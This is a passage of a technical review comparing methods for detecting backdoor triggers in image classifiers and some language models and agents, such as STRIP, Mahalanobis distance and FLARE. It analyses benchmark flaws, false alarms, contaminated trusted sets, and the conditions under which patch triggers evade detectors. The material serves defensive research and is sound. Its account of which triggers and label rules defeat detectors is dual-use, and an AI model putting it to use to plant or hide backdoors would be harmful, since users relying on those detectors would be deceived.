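A run-time detector doesn't change the network, so Keenan and colleagues needed a rule for giving it a DER. They count every rejected image as mishandled. Rejecting a triggered image lowers the ASR, and rejecting a clean image that the network would have classified correctly lowers clean accuracy. If both rates start near 100%, the DER is the average of the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images let through.

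Both shares depend on the threshold. Keenan and colleagues gave each run-time detector the threshold that maximized its DER, to compare every method at its best. But finding that threshold requires labelled triggered images, which the defender doesn't have.

In the earlier example of three clean and two triggered images, a threshold of 3 gives a DER of 0.83 because it flags one clean image, and a threshold of 6 gives 0.75 because it misses one triggered image. A researcher who knows the labels picks 3, but a defender who has seen only the clean scores has no reason to choose it and might well prefer 6, which avoids false alarms.

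For an easy patch, this advantage is small. Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold from clean images alone, and its result on the nine-pixel square corresponds to a DER of about 0.986. If a defender instead accepts 5% false alarms, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, even a detector that catches every triggered image scores only about 0.975, which is lower than some of the scores they published.

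Choosing the best threshold also keeps run-time detectors from scoring very low. If a detector is useless, the best threshold rejects nothing and the DER is 0.5. Repair methods have no such minimum, and Anti-Backdoor Learning, whose scores came from a public leaderboard with default settings, scored 0.020 on one traffic-sign network. Averages that mix both kinds of method therefore favour the detectors somewhat.

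On Tiny ImageNet, a detector that rejected every image would get a DER of 0.72 against Zhu and colleagues' BadNets network, because it would lower the ASR from 99.9% to zero and the clean accuracy from 56.1% to zero. Keenan and colleagues seem to have left this option out of their threshold search, since two versions of their own method scored exactly 0.5 on one Tiny ImageNet attack. Still, a DER of 0.7 on this dataset isn't good evidence that a detector can tell clean and triggered images apart.

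Only one of the seven attacks in their comparison, TrojanNN, used a small patch. The table gives average DERs at a 5% poisoning rate. The first two rows average over four datasets, and the last averages over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The online version is the class-wise score with concordance correlation, which was their best online method overall.

| | STRIP | Keenan and colleagues, online | Keenan and colleagues, offline |
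|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN (patch) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

STRIP does slightly better than the new online method on the patch, but little better than no defence on the warped images. A benchmark made up of patches would have ranked the two detectors in the wrong order for most other attacks.

Keenan and colleagues report that their online method's overall advantage over STRIP is statistically significant (p = 0.026). They singled out the best of three online versions after seeing the results, and a conservative correction for three attempts would raise p to about 0.08. The offline result, with p = 0.00002, doesn't have this problem.

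### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose a detector catches 98% of triggered images and rejects 2% of clean ones, on a network whose clean accuracy and ASR are both close to 100%. Its DER is (0.98 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.98. If a company runs it on a million images, 100 of which carry the trigger, it catches 98 of those and also rejects about 20,000 of the 999,900 clean images. Only about one in 205 of its roughly 20,100 alarms is correct.

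The usual test would not reveal this. For CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues used 5,000 clean images and 4,500 triggered ones, made by adding the trigger to clean images from outside the attacker's class. The same detector would raise 4,510 alarms on this test set, and 4,410 of them (98%) would be correct.

A different detector can have the same DER and be far more useful:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
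|---|---|---|
| Triggered images caught | 98% | 96% |
| Clean images rejected | 2% | 0.01% |
| DER | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Alarms on a million images, 100 of them triggered | about 20,100 | about 200 |
| Correct alarms among these | 98 | 96 |

Detector B misses two more triggered images than Detector A but raises about 19,900 fewer false alarms. Their DERs are equal because the DER averages rates, so a 2% false-alarm rate has the same effect on the score whether it applies to 5,000 images or a million. If Detector A's false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% while it still caught 98% of triggered images, its DER would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99, but the share of its alarms that were correct would rise from 0.5% to almost half.

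The AUROC has the same limitation. If 0.5% of clean images score higher than every triggered image and the rest score lower than every triggered image, the AUROC is 0.995. But to catch even one triggered image, the user has to accept about 5,000 false alarms per million clean images.

The figure of 100 triggered images in a million is an assumption, and the true share depends on the attacker. If a tenth of all images were triggered, 84% of Detector A's alarms would be correct. But an attacker who wants to make a particular car run a particular stop sign needs the trigger to appear only there, so the defender can't count on seeing it more often.

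### How many clean images would settle the matter?

Even if a detector makes no errors on the test set, the number of images limits what the result can prove. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 5,000 independent clean images is (1 − p)^5000, which is 5% when p is 0.06%. So with 95% confidence, a perfect result shows only that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.06%, or 600 per million clean images. If 100 of every million images contained the trigger, there could still be six false alarms for every correct one.

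A researcher would need about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. The test sets in *BackdoorBench* are too small. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet each have 10,000 test images, and the German traffic sign dataset has 12,630. Training images are a poor substitute because the network has already fitted them. Setting aside trusted images for the detector reduces the number further. Keenan and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-10 test set for this, which left only 5,000 clean images for the test.

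The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the threshold before looking at the test images. If they instead chose the threshold that gave the best result on those images, as in the DER comparison, that choice partly explains the absence of false alarms.

The number of clean images also limits a defender who sets the threshold in advance. Xian and colleagues use the highest clean score as the threshold when there are too few clean images for their guarantee. If the n clean images and a new one come from the same source, and the detector was fitted without them, the new image is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores. On average, one in n + 1 new clean images will therefore set off the alarm. With 1,000 clean images, that is about 1,000 false alarms per million. Reducing the rate to 100 per million would take about 10,000 clean images.

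Testing on more images still wouldn't show how the detector does on other networks, so a test with thousands of images and one network has a sample size of one for that question. *BackdoorBench* notes that an attack's strength often varies a lot when researchers repeat it with a different random choice of images to poison. Xian and colleagues repeated each of their experiments ten times, with standard errors below 0.01, so their near-perfect AUROCs on BadNets are at least unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

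### Problems in the benchmark's data

Keenan and colleagues downloaded their image classifiers from BackdoorBench and took the results of five repair methods from its public leaderboard. They found several faults while doing so.

For Tiny ImageNet, the leaderboard listed the same clean accuracy and the same ASR at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%. This was true of BadNets, the blended picture, and SSBA, an attack that makes a different faint trigger for each image. Networks trained on different data would be very unlikely to match exactly for all three attacks, and Keenan and colleagues call it a data entry error. They couldn't rebuild the triggered images for two other attacks because the download lacked necessary files.

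Keenan and colleagues left out BadNets because they couldn't reproduce its published attack success rates, and this is the fault that matters most for patches. They don't say how large the difference was or what caused it. The network might have learned the trigger badly, or the triggered test images might not match the patch used in training.

Leaving BadNets out was reasonable, because a detector's score means little when the trigger often fails. Suppose the trigger works on only 80% of the images that carry it. The network presumably processes many of the other 20% more or less normally. A detector that flagged exactly the images on which the backdoor was active, and ranked the other triggered images like clean ones, would get an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9, even though it made no mistake about the mechanism.

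As a result, the comparison in which their method performed best does not include the most widely used patch trigger. The networks they kept look sound, because clean accuracy and attack success rate on their half of the test images were within one percentage point of the values for the full test set. Where the two values differed, they used the one less favourable to their own method.

These findings contradict the claim in *BackdoorBench* that users can reproduce any leaderboard result from the downloadable files. The paper dates from 2024, before the complaints, and any public reply from the maintainers is hard to find.

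### Triggers among the trusted images

Near-perfect scores usually come from tests with a trusted set that researchers know to be clean. A defender may have collected the trusted images from the same source as the poisoned training data. Keenan and colleagues' contamination test with a blended trigger also covered two other online versions of their detector, whose AUROC fell less than that of the class-wise score:

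| Trusted set | Plain average | Class-wise, correlation | Class-wise, concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| All with strong random noise | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

The class-wise score is the best version with a clean trusted set but the worst at 5% contamination. This may be because the detector groups trusted pictures by the network's own answers, which would put all the triggered ones in the attacker's class. With ten equal classes, triggered pictures making up 5% of the whole set would be about a third of that group, and the class-wise score uses the group that best matches a new picture. Strong noise harms this version even more than contamination does, so a poor camera could matter more than an attacker. Noise hardly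 affects the plain average.

Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance should also suffer, because triggered images in the trusted set inflate the variance in exactly the direction that gives the patch away. Suppose the patch moves the activations by a distance s along a direction in which clean images have a variance of 1, and a share ε of the trusted images carries it. The detector then estimates the variance in that direction as 1 + ε(1 − ε)s², and a new patched image lies about (1 − ε)s from the estimated mean. The patch adds roughly

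(1 − ε)²s² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)s²)

to the image's score. However large s becomes, this can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 at 1% contamination and only 19 at 5%. In the earlier example of a layer with 512 activations, clean scores have a standard deviation of 32, so an extra 19 is easy to overlook. For s = 32, 5% contamination would lower the AUROC from 1.000 to about 0.66, and a stronger patch would hardly help. The exact figure won't carry over to a real network, but a strong trigger evidently gives no protection against a contaminated trusted set.

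One advantage of patches is that people can often spot them. Someone looking through a few hundred trusted images will usually notice a checkerboard in the corner, though perhaps not a single altered pixel. They are much less likely to notice a faint blended picture or a slight warp.

### Choosing between detectors that all score near 1

An AUROC near 1 doesn't measure the size of the gap between clean and triggered scores. Users need to know that gap if they expect weaker triggers or have to set the threshold from clean images. The detectors also differ in what the user must provide.

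| | STRIP | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | outputs only | activations | weights and gradients |
| Clean images in the main tests | 100 to blend with each picture, and more to set a threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 for CIFAR-10 |
| Runs of the network per picture | 100 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Time for a million pictures | 50 minutes | about that of ordinary use | 33 hours |

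The times for STRIP and for Keenan and colleagues' method are based on their measurements with a ResNet-18 on an H100 graphics processor. A company that expects only patches under an all-to-one rule gains little from the extra time the slowest method takes. A company that can't read the network's activations has to use something like STRIP anyway.

The slow method makes more sense as the second check that Keenan and colleagues suggest. If the first detector catches 98% of triggered images and flags 2% of clean ones, about 20,100 of the million pictures remain, and checking these takes 40 minutes instead of 33 hours. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 400 false alarms would remain and 96 of the 100 triggered images would still be caught. But both detectors may tend to flag the same clean pictures, which would leave more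 false alarms. Keenan and colleagues expect their signal to differ from that of activations, but leave measuring the difference to future work.

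## Is the detector finding an odd mechanism or an odd picture?

A patched picture differs from the trusted ones both in how the network processes it and in having a patch on it. In Gu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the corner where the trigger is added is dark in every original picture, so a one-line program that checks that corner would separate patched digits from clean ones with an AUROC of 1, without running the network.

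A detector could score perfectly on patch triggers just by recognizing unfamiliar pictures. ARC wanted detectors to recognize anomalous processing, which is different because a model can process a strange picture normally or an ordinary one anomalously. The usual test can't distinguish these two kinds of detector, because in that test every picture the model processes anomalously is also strange.

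The earlier example of a layer with 512 activations shows how well the usual test can hide the difference. Suppose any small patch shifts the activations by a length u just because it is unfamiliar, and the backdoor adds a shift of length m at right angles to it. An inert patch, one that doesn't set off the backdoor, causes only the shift u. If the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, it ranks triggered pictures above pictures with an inert patch with

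AUROC ≈ Φ( m² / √(2048 + 8u² + 4m²) )

| Shift from the unfamiliar patch, u | Shift from the backdoor, m | AUROC, triggered against clean | AUROC, inert patch against clean | AUROC, triggered against inert patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

Papers usually report only the AUROC for triggered against clean pictures. It is 1.000 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a detector that uses no information about the backdoor (top row) from one that responds only to the backdoor (bottom row).

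### Controls that would separate the two

Five additional tests could show what a detector responds to.

| Control | A high score suggests | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same patched pictures in a network trained without poison | The detector responds to the patch itself | The signal comes from what the poisoning did to the network |
| Score an inert patch of similar size in the backdoored network | The detector flags patches in general | The detector responds to something specific to the trigger |
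| Score patched pictures that already belong to the attacker's class | The detector responds to the patch or the active backdoor, even if the label is correct | The detector needs a conflict between the patch and the rest of the picture |
| Put harmless patches in the trusted set, then score triggered pictures | The trigger has an effect that other patches lack | The detector was flagging patches in general |
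| Give the same task to a detector that sees only pixels | The task doesn't require looking at the network | The picture alone doesn't give the trigger away |

A high score in a clean network can be correct. Gu and colleagues' yellow square made even a network without a backdoor less accurate, so it evidently changed how that network processed some signs. A researcher could reduce this effect by scoring only pictures that the clean network labels the same way with and without the patch.

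The best inert patch may be the trigger itself in another place. *PASTA* tested networks on ImageNet in which the patch worked only near its original corner. In a network like these, moving the patch to the opposite corner would keep its pixels the same but would not change the predicted label. Filters in the first layer would still respond to the patch, so a detector that reads early layers would probably flag it, while one that reads later layers might not.

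Patched pictures that already show the attacker's target class are harder to interpret, because the object and the patch both support the same label. A reply in the discussion of Jenner and colleagues' proposal describes the same difficulty with text. If an adversarial prompt leads a model to the correct answer, it is hard to know to what extent the anomalous mechanism is present.

Harmless patches in the trusted set affect Mahalanobis scores by the same arithmetic as contamination. If half of the trusted pictures had such patches, having a patch could by itself add at most 1 to a new picture's score. A shift that only the trigger causes would still count in full.

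No one seems to have published results for any of the first four controls using a mechanistic anomaly detector on a patch-triggered image classifier. Researchers have tried the pixels-only baseline, but not in a form that matches the detector's task. The other evidence comes from related experiments, several of them on language models.

### Clean networks and weak backdoors

*IBD-PSC* (2024) detects triggered pictures by amplifying a network's weights and checking whether its confidence stays high. For the clean-network control, the paper reports results for clean pictures but not for patched ones. On networks trained without poison, the detector flagged fewer than 3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than 1% on a subset of ImageNet and about 6% of German traffic signs, where the paper attributes the higher rate to overfitting. These rates only show how often the detector raises an alarm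 when neither the picture nor the network is unusual.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes an older detector by Kwon and colleagues. They train a second network on clean data, run each new picture through both it and the suspect network, and raise an alarm if the labels differ. An odd picture that both networks label alike doesn't set off the alarm. But the detector can be no better than the second network. If the suspect network is 95% accurate and the second one 90%, they must disagree on at least 5% of clean pictures.

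Christiano and colleagues use a similar idea in their theoretical game, which removes the confound by design. The trigger looks like any other input, so a defender who looked only at the input would be right half the time. With unlimited computing time, the defender can do better by using labelled samples to predict the label the input should get. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the model's answer. Each prediction must use few samples, since a large set might include inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original. This strategy never examines the model's inner workings, so even a test without the confound doesn't force a detector to do so.

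Language models offer a more direct comparison. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to give a hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a certain tag, and tested detectors at three points during training. The table shows two detectors that read activations. One, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct normal activations and flags those it reconstructs badly.

| Training examples seen | Tagged prompts that set off the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | Autoencoder, AUROC |
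|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.544 |
| 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.801 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.956 |

The tag in the prompt was the same throughout, so a detector that only noticed the tag should have scored about the same each time. Much of the signal must therefore come from what the model learned. This is good evidence that detectors based on activations can respond to more than an odd input, at least in text. It doesn't show whether Keenan and colleagues' own method does so, because that method's AUROC was already 0.999 at the first test and could hardly improve.

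### Triggers that don't fire

Keenan and colleagues included only those tagged prompts that had set off the backdoor when they calculated these AUROCs. This made the anomalous group cleaner but removed a ready-made control, the tagged prompts that had not set it off. With a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoor worked on only 48% of the tagged prompts after 1,024 training examples, so about 160 of the 313 contained the trigger but did not get the hostile reply. If the detector gave those prompts low scores, it would be responding to the backdoor and not to the tag.

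*SpecGuard* (2026) does describe such cases. It uses a small draft model to predict a language model's next words and treats a low share of accepted predictions as suspicious. When a trigger fails to activate the backdoor, the model answers normally, so the predictions are accurate and the score looks normal. *SpecGuard* counts these cases as misses, but a detector of mechanisms ought to let them through. The method passes this control by design, because it compares outputs and can't detect an odd input that leaves the output unchanged. STRIP should let inert patches through for the same reason.

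*IDEA* (2026) comes closest to testing an inert patch in a backdoored network. It tests Patch and Grounding, two backdoored agents that operate software through its graphical interface, on screens with six kinds of harmless change, such as an added banner. The changes didn't set off the backdoors. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance flagged 0.7% to 1.1% of the changed steps, compared with 0.9% to 1.2% of steps without a change. *IDEA*'s own score still ranked the steps at which Patch responded to its trigger above the changed ones, with an AUROC of 1.000.

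This result suggests that the detector is finding an odd mechanism rather than an odd picture, but banners are common on real screens and the agents have probably learned to ignore them. A checkerboard on a photograph of a cat is much less familiar, so the result may not carry over to patch triggers.

### Correct answers and unfamiliar names

Keenan and colleagues' image tests left out triggered pictures of the attacker's class. EleutherAI's language models provide a comparable case, because their accurate and unreliable rules give the same answer to some questions. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.866 on those questions and 0.856 on the others. The best offline detector scored 0.926 on those questions and 0.964 on the others. These detectors evidently didn't need a wrong answer to detect the unusual rule, though they might still have been responding to the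 name.

EleutherAI had noticed that problem in the first version of the task, where accurate prompts contained the name "Alice" and unreliable ones "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly by checking which name was present. It therefore gave each rule a set of names. The trusted prompts used four of the accurate names, while the test prompts used new names for both rules, so normal test prompts also contained something unfamiliar. The original detection method, which had averaged an AUROC of 0.95, did significantly worse. At least part of its earlier success may have come from the wording of the prompts.

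A patch benchmark could copy this design by putting various harmless patches on the trusted pictures and different harmless patches on the normal test pictures. Keenan and colleagues' test with warped pictures in the trusted set only loosely resembles this design. The warping looked nothing like the blended trigger that the detector had to find, so the triggered pictures remained just as unfamiliar as before. Their test with noise is a little more informative. Moderate noise on every trusted picture made the trusted set look different from the clean test pictures, but the AUROC of all three online scores stayed at 0.966 or above. The detector could still match clean pictures with noisy ones, which suggests that it depends on more than surface similarity. Stronger noise did harm the class-wise score.

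### A detector that sees only the picture

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built a detector that doesn't use the attacked network. It first uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each picture as a sum of cosine waves. Colours in photographs mostly change gradually, so low-frequency waves make up most of the picture, and the average strength of the waves falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. A patch has sharp edges, which require high-frequency waves, so it adds to the part of the spectrum where normal pictures contain little, much as it changes activations that hardly vary on trusted pictures.

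Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the spectra of clean pictures from those of pictures they had altered with random white or coloured blocks, noise, shadows or faint blends with other pictures. The test triggers did not appear in the training data. The table gives the results for BadNets, including those for a version of the detector that received raw pixels. Half the test pictures were clean, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy. PubFig is a set of photographs of public figures' faces.

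| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum: triggered pictures caught | 90.5% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Spectrum: clean pictures flagged | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.5% |
| Raw pixels: triggered pictures caught | 1.4% | 17.4% | 72.3% |
| Raw pixels: clean pictures flagged | 1.9% | 19.6% | 66.2% |

The spectrum shows that most of the information needed to find the patch is in the picture, but the version with raw pixels flagged clean pictures about as often as triggered ones. A researcher who used raw pixels as the baseline would conclude that finding the patch requires access to the network. Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues might have drawn the same conclusion from their own failures on raw pixels.

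Zeng and colleagues' detector had an advantage because it was trained on pasted blocks, which roughly resemble the triggers it had to find. A mechanistic anomaly detector gets no such training. A fairer baseline would measure the Mahalanobis distance between a new picture's spectrum and the spectra of trusted pictures, but no such comparison seems to have been published. If this baseline scored close to 1 on BadNets, a similar score from activations would be weak evidence about mechanisms. Researchers could also choose a trigger that the baseline misses, such as the faint, smooth pattern without high frequencies that Zeng and colleagues made.

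### Adversarial pictures

An adversarial picture contains small changes, computed for a particular network, that make the network give a wrong answer. It usually looks normal to a person. Nobody has trained the network to misbehave, so Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial pictures may be a better stand-in than backdoors for a model that starts behaving badly only after training.

EleutherAI ran an exploratory test with two image classifiers, an ordinary one and a robust one trained to resist adversarial changes. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial pictures with an AUROC of around 0.8 in the ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance in the robust one. EleutherAI also tried attribution patching along the activations' main directions of variation. The results depended heavily on the layer in the ordinary classifier, while in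 the robust one they were slightly above chance and fairly even across layers.

The difference between the classifiers could mean that the detector responds to what the network does with the picture. A robust network should react less to small changes, leaving the detector little to find. However, EleutherAI doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded. If many of them failed against the robust classifier, the detector's chance-level score there could be correct, because there would be few anomalies to detect. If they succeeded, the detector missed real anomalies.

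Keenan and colleagues tested their offline method on adversarial pictures in a clean ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, which changes the picture in many small steps, and 0.972 for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. It was lower for FGSM, which takes a single step (0.880), and for Square, which tries random changes without using gradients (0.888). The method can score almost as high in a network without a backdoor as it does on backdoors. Most people would probably call the processing of an adversarial picture unusual, so this alone isn't a fault.

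But a picture that looks normal to a person may still have oddities that a program can detect. Zeng and colleagues' spectrum detector caught 99.99% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a trigger optimized to be invisible. To show that the network's response matters, a researcher would need to compare adversarial pictures with pictures that contain random noise of the same strength, which changes the pixels about as much but rarely changes the network's label.

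### Pictures of unfamiliar things

Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting pictures that don't belong to the classes a network knows. Its "near" pictures resemble the familiar ones more than its "far" pictures do. The table compares the method's AUROCs with those of two detectors that use activations. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a picture's activations are from those of the most similar known pictures.

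| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenan and colleagues, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Keenan and colleagues, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

Their method clearly responds to unfamiliar pictures, though the older nearest-neighbour method is better at detecting those that resemble the training data. For this test, however, they scored pictures by how much all the class probabilities changed when they altered the weights, instead of using the loss on the predicted label. The version that detects backdoors might therefore respond more or less strongly to unfamiliar pictures.

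Results for the Mahalanobis distance unexpectedly support the idea that the detector finds an odd mechanism. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 0.897 for far pictures, while Xian and colleagues' version reached 1.0 for BadNets. A photograph of something quite different seems a bigger change than a small patch on a cat, so if the detector measured only how odd a picture looks, the far pictures should be at least as easy to detect. The comparison is rough because the networks and the details of the two detectors differed, but it fits the idea that the patch activates neurons that other pictures do not.

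In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues ran clean, triggered, adversarial and unfamiliar pictures through the same backdoored CIFAR-10 network. The trigger was a blended picture, and the unfamiliar pictures showed house numbers. They plotted the pictures according to how closely their losses moved together when the weights changed. The house numbers formed groups far from everything else, and the triggered pictures separated from clean pictures of the attacker's class. The correlations can therefore be used to tell an unfamiliar picture from a triggered one. A detector that reduces them to a single distance from the trusted set loses that distinction and flags both.

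Researchers who work on detecting unfamiliar pictures don't always distinguish an odd mechanism from an odd picture. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) treats triggered pictures simply as out-of-distribution pictures, compares its detector with STRIP on them, and presents the result as a sign that the detector is versatile.

### Would it matter to the user?

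Someone who runs a traffic-sign classifier may not care why the detector flags an image. A stop sign with a strange sticker is worth checking even if the sticker isn't a trigger, because networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, similarly describe their detectors as flagging test points that differ substantially from the training environment.

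This is a reasonable position as long as ordinary inputs stay the same. When Zeng and colleagues moved their spectrum detector from German traffic signs to Chinese ones, it flagged about 71% of clean pictures, up from 12%. Adjusting it with 100 clean Chinese signs reduced the rate to 33%, which is still far too high if triggers are rare. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 63% of clean German signs, and a similar adjustment reduced this to 17%. In both cases the detector still caught most of the BadNets triggers, so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

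Detectors that read activations face the same risk. A new camera that shifted the activations of every clean picture would set off the detector as often as a patch that caused the same shift. In the layer with 512 activations, a shift of length 16 would make the detector flag nearly every picture. Patch benchmarks don't measure these false alarms when the trusted pictures and the clean test pictures come from the same dataset. Jenner and colleagues say that such a shift between trusted and normal untrusted inputs could make a task harder.

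The six harmless changes tested in *IDEA* didn't raise the alarm rate, but the paper cautions that this result covers only those changes. *SpecGuard* recommends setting thresholds separately for each kind of use, or updating them continuously. Resetting the threshold works well against a strong trigger in the 512-activation example. If a new camera shifts every picture by 16 and the user resets the threshold, a backdoor that adds another 16 still gives an AUROC of 1.000, as in the third row of the first table. But the user needs clean pictures from the new camera to reset the threshold safely, because any triggered pictures in the set would raise it.

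An alarm for unfamiliar pictures also can't catch an anomaly that occurs on an ordinary-looking input, so it may be better to keep the signal for odd pictures separate from the signal for odd mechanisms. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) combines two detectors. The first detects unfamiliar features, and the second detects an unusual link between features and label by comparing the network with a separate classifier trained on clean data. A user who read the two separately could treat their alarms differently. A new camera should mostly set off the first, while a working trigger should set off both.

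## When is a patch trigger harder to detect?

Most of the near-perfect scores come from setups where the label rule is all-to-one, the attacker poisons at least 1% of the training images, and a convolutional network sorts small images into 10 to 43 classes. Changing one of these conditions can make a patch much harder to detect.

### The label rule

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) planted BadNets patches in ResNet-18 networks under both label rules, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 each time. Their all-to-all rule changes class i to class i + 1, and the last class to the first. They then searched the training images with several detectors, including their own, FLARE. Two of the others, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, were designed for use at run time. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC does much the same with the weights.

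| | All-to-one: poisoned images caught | All-to-one: clean images flagged | All-to-all: poisoned images caught | All-to-all: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 99.54% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 10.02% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% | 19.44% | 20.38% | 19.89% |
| IBD-PSC | 100% | 5.65% | 7.56% | 5.82% |
| FLARE | 100% | 0.00% | 100% | 0.00% |

Under the all-to-all rule, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC flag poisoned images hardly more often than clean ones. Like STRIP, both rely on the patch alone deciding the label, but under this rule the label also depends on the object. Consistent with this, heatmaps that Hou and colleagues computed show that the region responsible for the label lay around the patch under the all-to-one rule but in other parts of the image under the all-to-all rule.

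The all-to-all backdoor was also weaker, with an attack success rate of 83.4% compared with 100%. The lower success rate can't explain results this poor, since the trigger still worked on about five out of six images.

Hou and colleagues also tested an attack that patches only pictures of the attacker's class and leaves their labels true. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC caught all the patched pictures, while Activation Clustering caught none. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, an entire class, so Activation Clustering may have failed because that class had no clean pictures to separate from the patched ones. Clean accuracy fell to 84.2%, about ten points below that of an unpoisoned network, as one would expect if the network had never been trained on that class without the patch.

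### The layer

Hou and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the activations of 2,000 training images at several layers. Under the all-to-all rule, poisoned and clean images separated clearly in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but less clearly in deep ones. Many detectors read only the last hidden layer, so they don't use the layers where the separation is clearest.

The final layer's arithmetic gives a reason. Suppose the patch added the same vector s to the last hidden activations of every picture. The score of class k would then change by a fixed amount δ_k = v_k · s, whatever the picture showed. On a clean picture of class i, the correct class beats the next one by some margin m_i, which is positive. To turn every class into the next, the patch would need

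δ_{i+1} − δ_i > m_i for every class i

When these inequalities are added around the full circle of classes, the left side is zero because each δ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right side is positive, so the inequalities can't all hold. A single shared shift therefore can't carry out an all-to-all rule, though it can send every picture to one class. By the last hidden layer, the effect of the patch must differ from class to class, and triggered pictures end up spread over all the classes. In earlier layers, the patch can still cause the same shift in every picture, because later layers can combine that shift with information about the object.

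The patch may still leave a shared shift in the last hidden layer, even if that shift doesn't produce the label. Activation Clustering uses that layer's activations, and its result suggests that such a shift was present. It flagged about 4,500 clean images but only 2 of the 5,000 poisoned ones, whereas flagging a tenth of the images at random would have caught about 500 poisoned ones. Each label covers about 4,500 clean and 500 poisoned images under this rule, so the method probably separated one class almost perfectly and then discarded the clean cluster instead of the poisoned one. When Hou and colleagues retrained the network on the remaining images, clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.8%, about the loss expected if one of the ten classes had disappeared. In Chen and colleagues' own all-to-all test, on MNIST, the method had worked almost perfectly.

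FLARE uses every hidden layer rather than a single one. For each filter, it records the most unusual output, judged by the batch normalization layer's stored mean and variance. It combines these values into one long list per image, compresses the lists, and splits the whole training set into two clusters. If the clean classes form separate groups, it leaves out the last layers one by one until the clean images form one group. It labels as poisoned the cluster that lasts longest as the required density rises. When FLARE recorded one value per layer instead of one per filter, it caught 89.6% of the poisoned images under the all-to-all rule, down from 100%.

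Some triggers are designed to keep the activations of patched and clean images from separating. In a test with one of these triggers, FLARE caught 92.1% of the poisoned images.

FLARE finds poisoned images by their similarity to one another, so it isn't an online detector. A detector with a trusted set could still use the idea by measuring the Mahalanobis distance in shallow and middle layers too. This may cause more alarms for inert patches, since early layers also respond to them. On Tiny ImageNet, the all-to-all trigger worked on only 22.9% of test images, yet FLARE caught every poisoned training image. The network may have memorized the false labels of those images, or FLARE may have mostly been detecting the patch.

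### The poisoning rate

Poisoning fewer images weakens the training signal for the trigger. Keenan and colleagues measured the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) at poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.1%, which is 50 images in CIFAR-10. All the methods did worse as the rate fell. Between 5% and 0.1%, the average DER fell from 0.93 to 0.63 for their best online method, from 0.83 to 0.59 for the best older defence, and from 0.97 to 0.70 for their offline method. These averages cover several attacks, most of them image-wide, and exclude BadNets, so they show the general trend but not how DER changes for a patch trigger.

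Part of the fall comes from weaker attacks, which lower the highest possible DER. *BackdoorBench* found that without a defence the attack success rate mostly rises with the poisoning rate. The offline method's DER of 0.70 is possible only if the attack success rate averages at least 40%, which means a perfect detector would have averaged at least 0.70. The online method averaged only 0.63, so the triggered images it missed and the correctly classified clean images it rejected together come to at least 14 percentage points.

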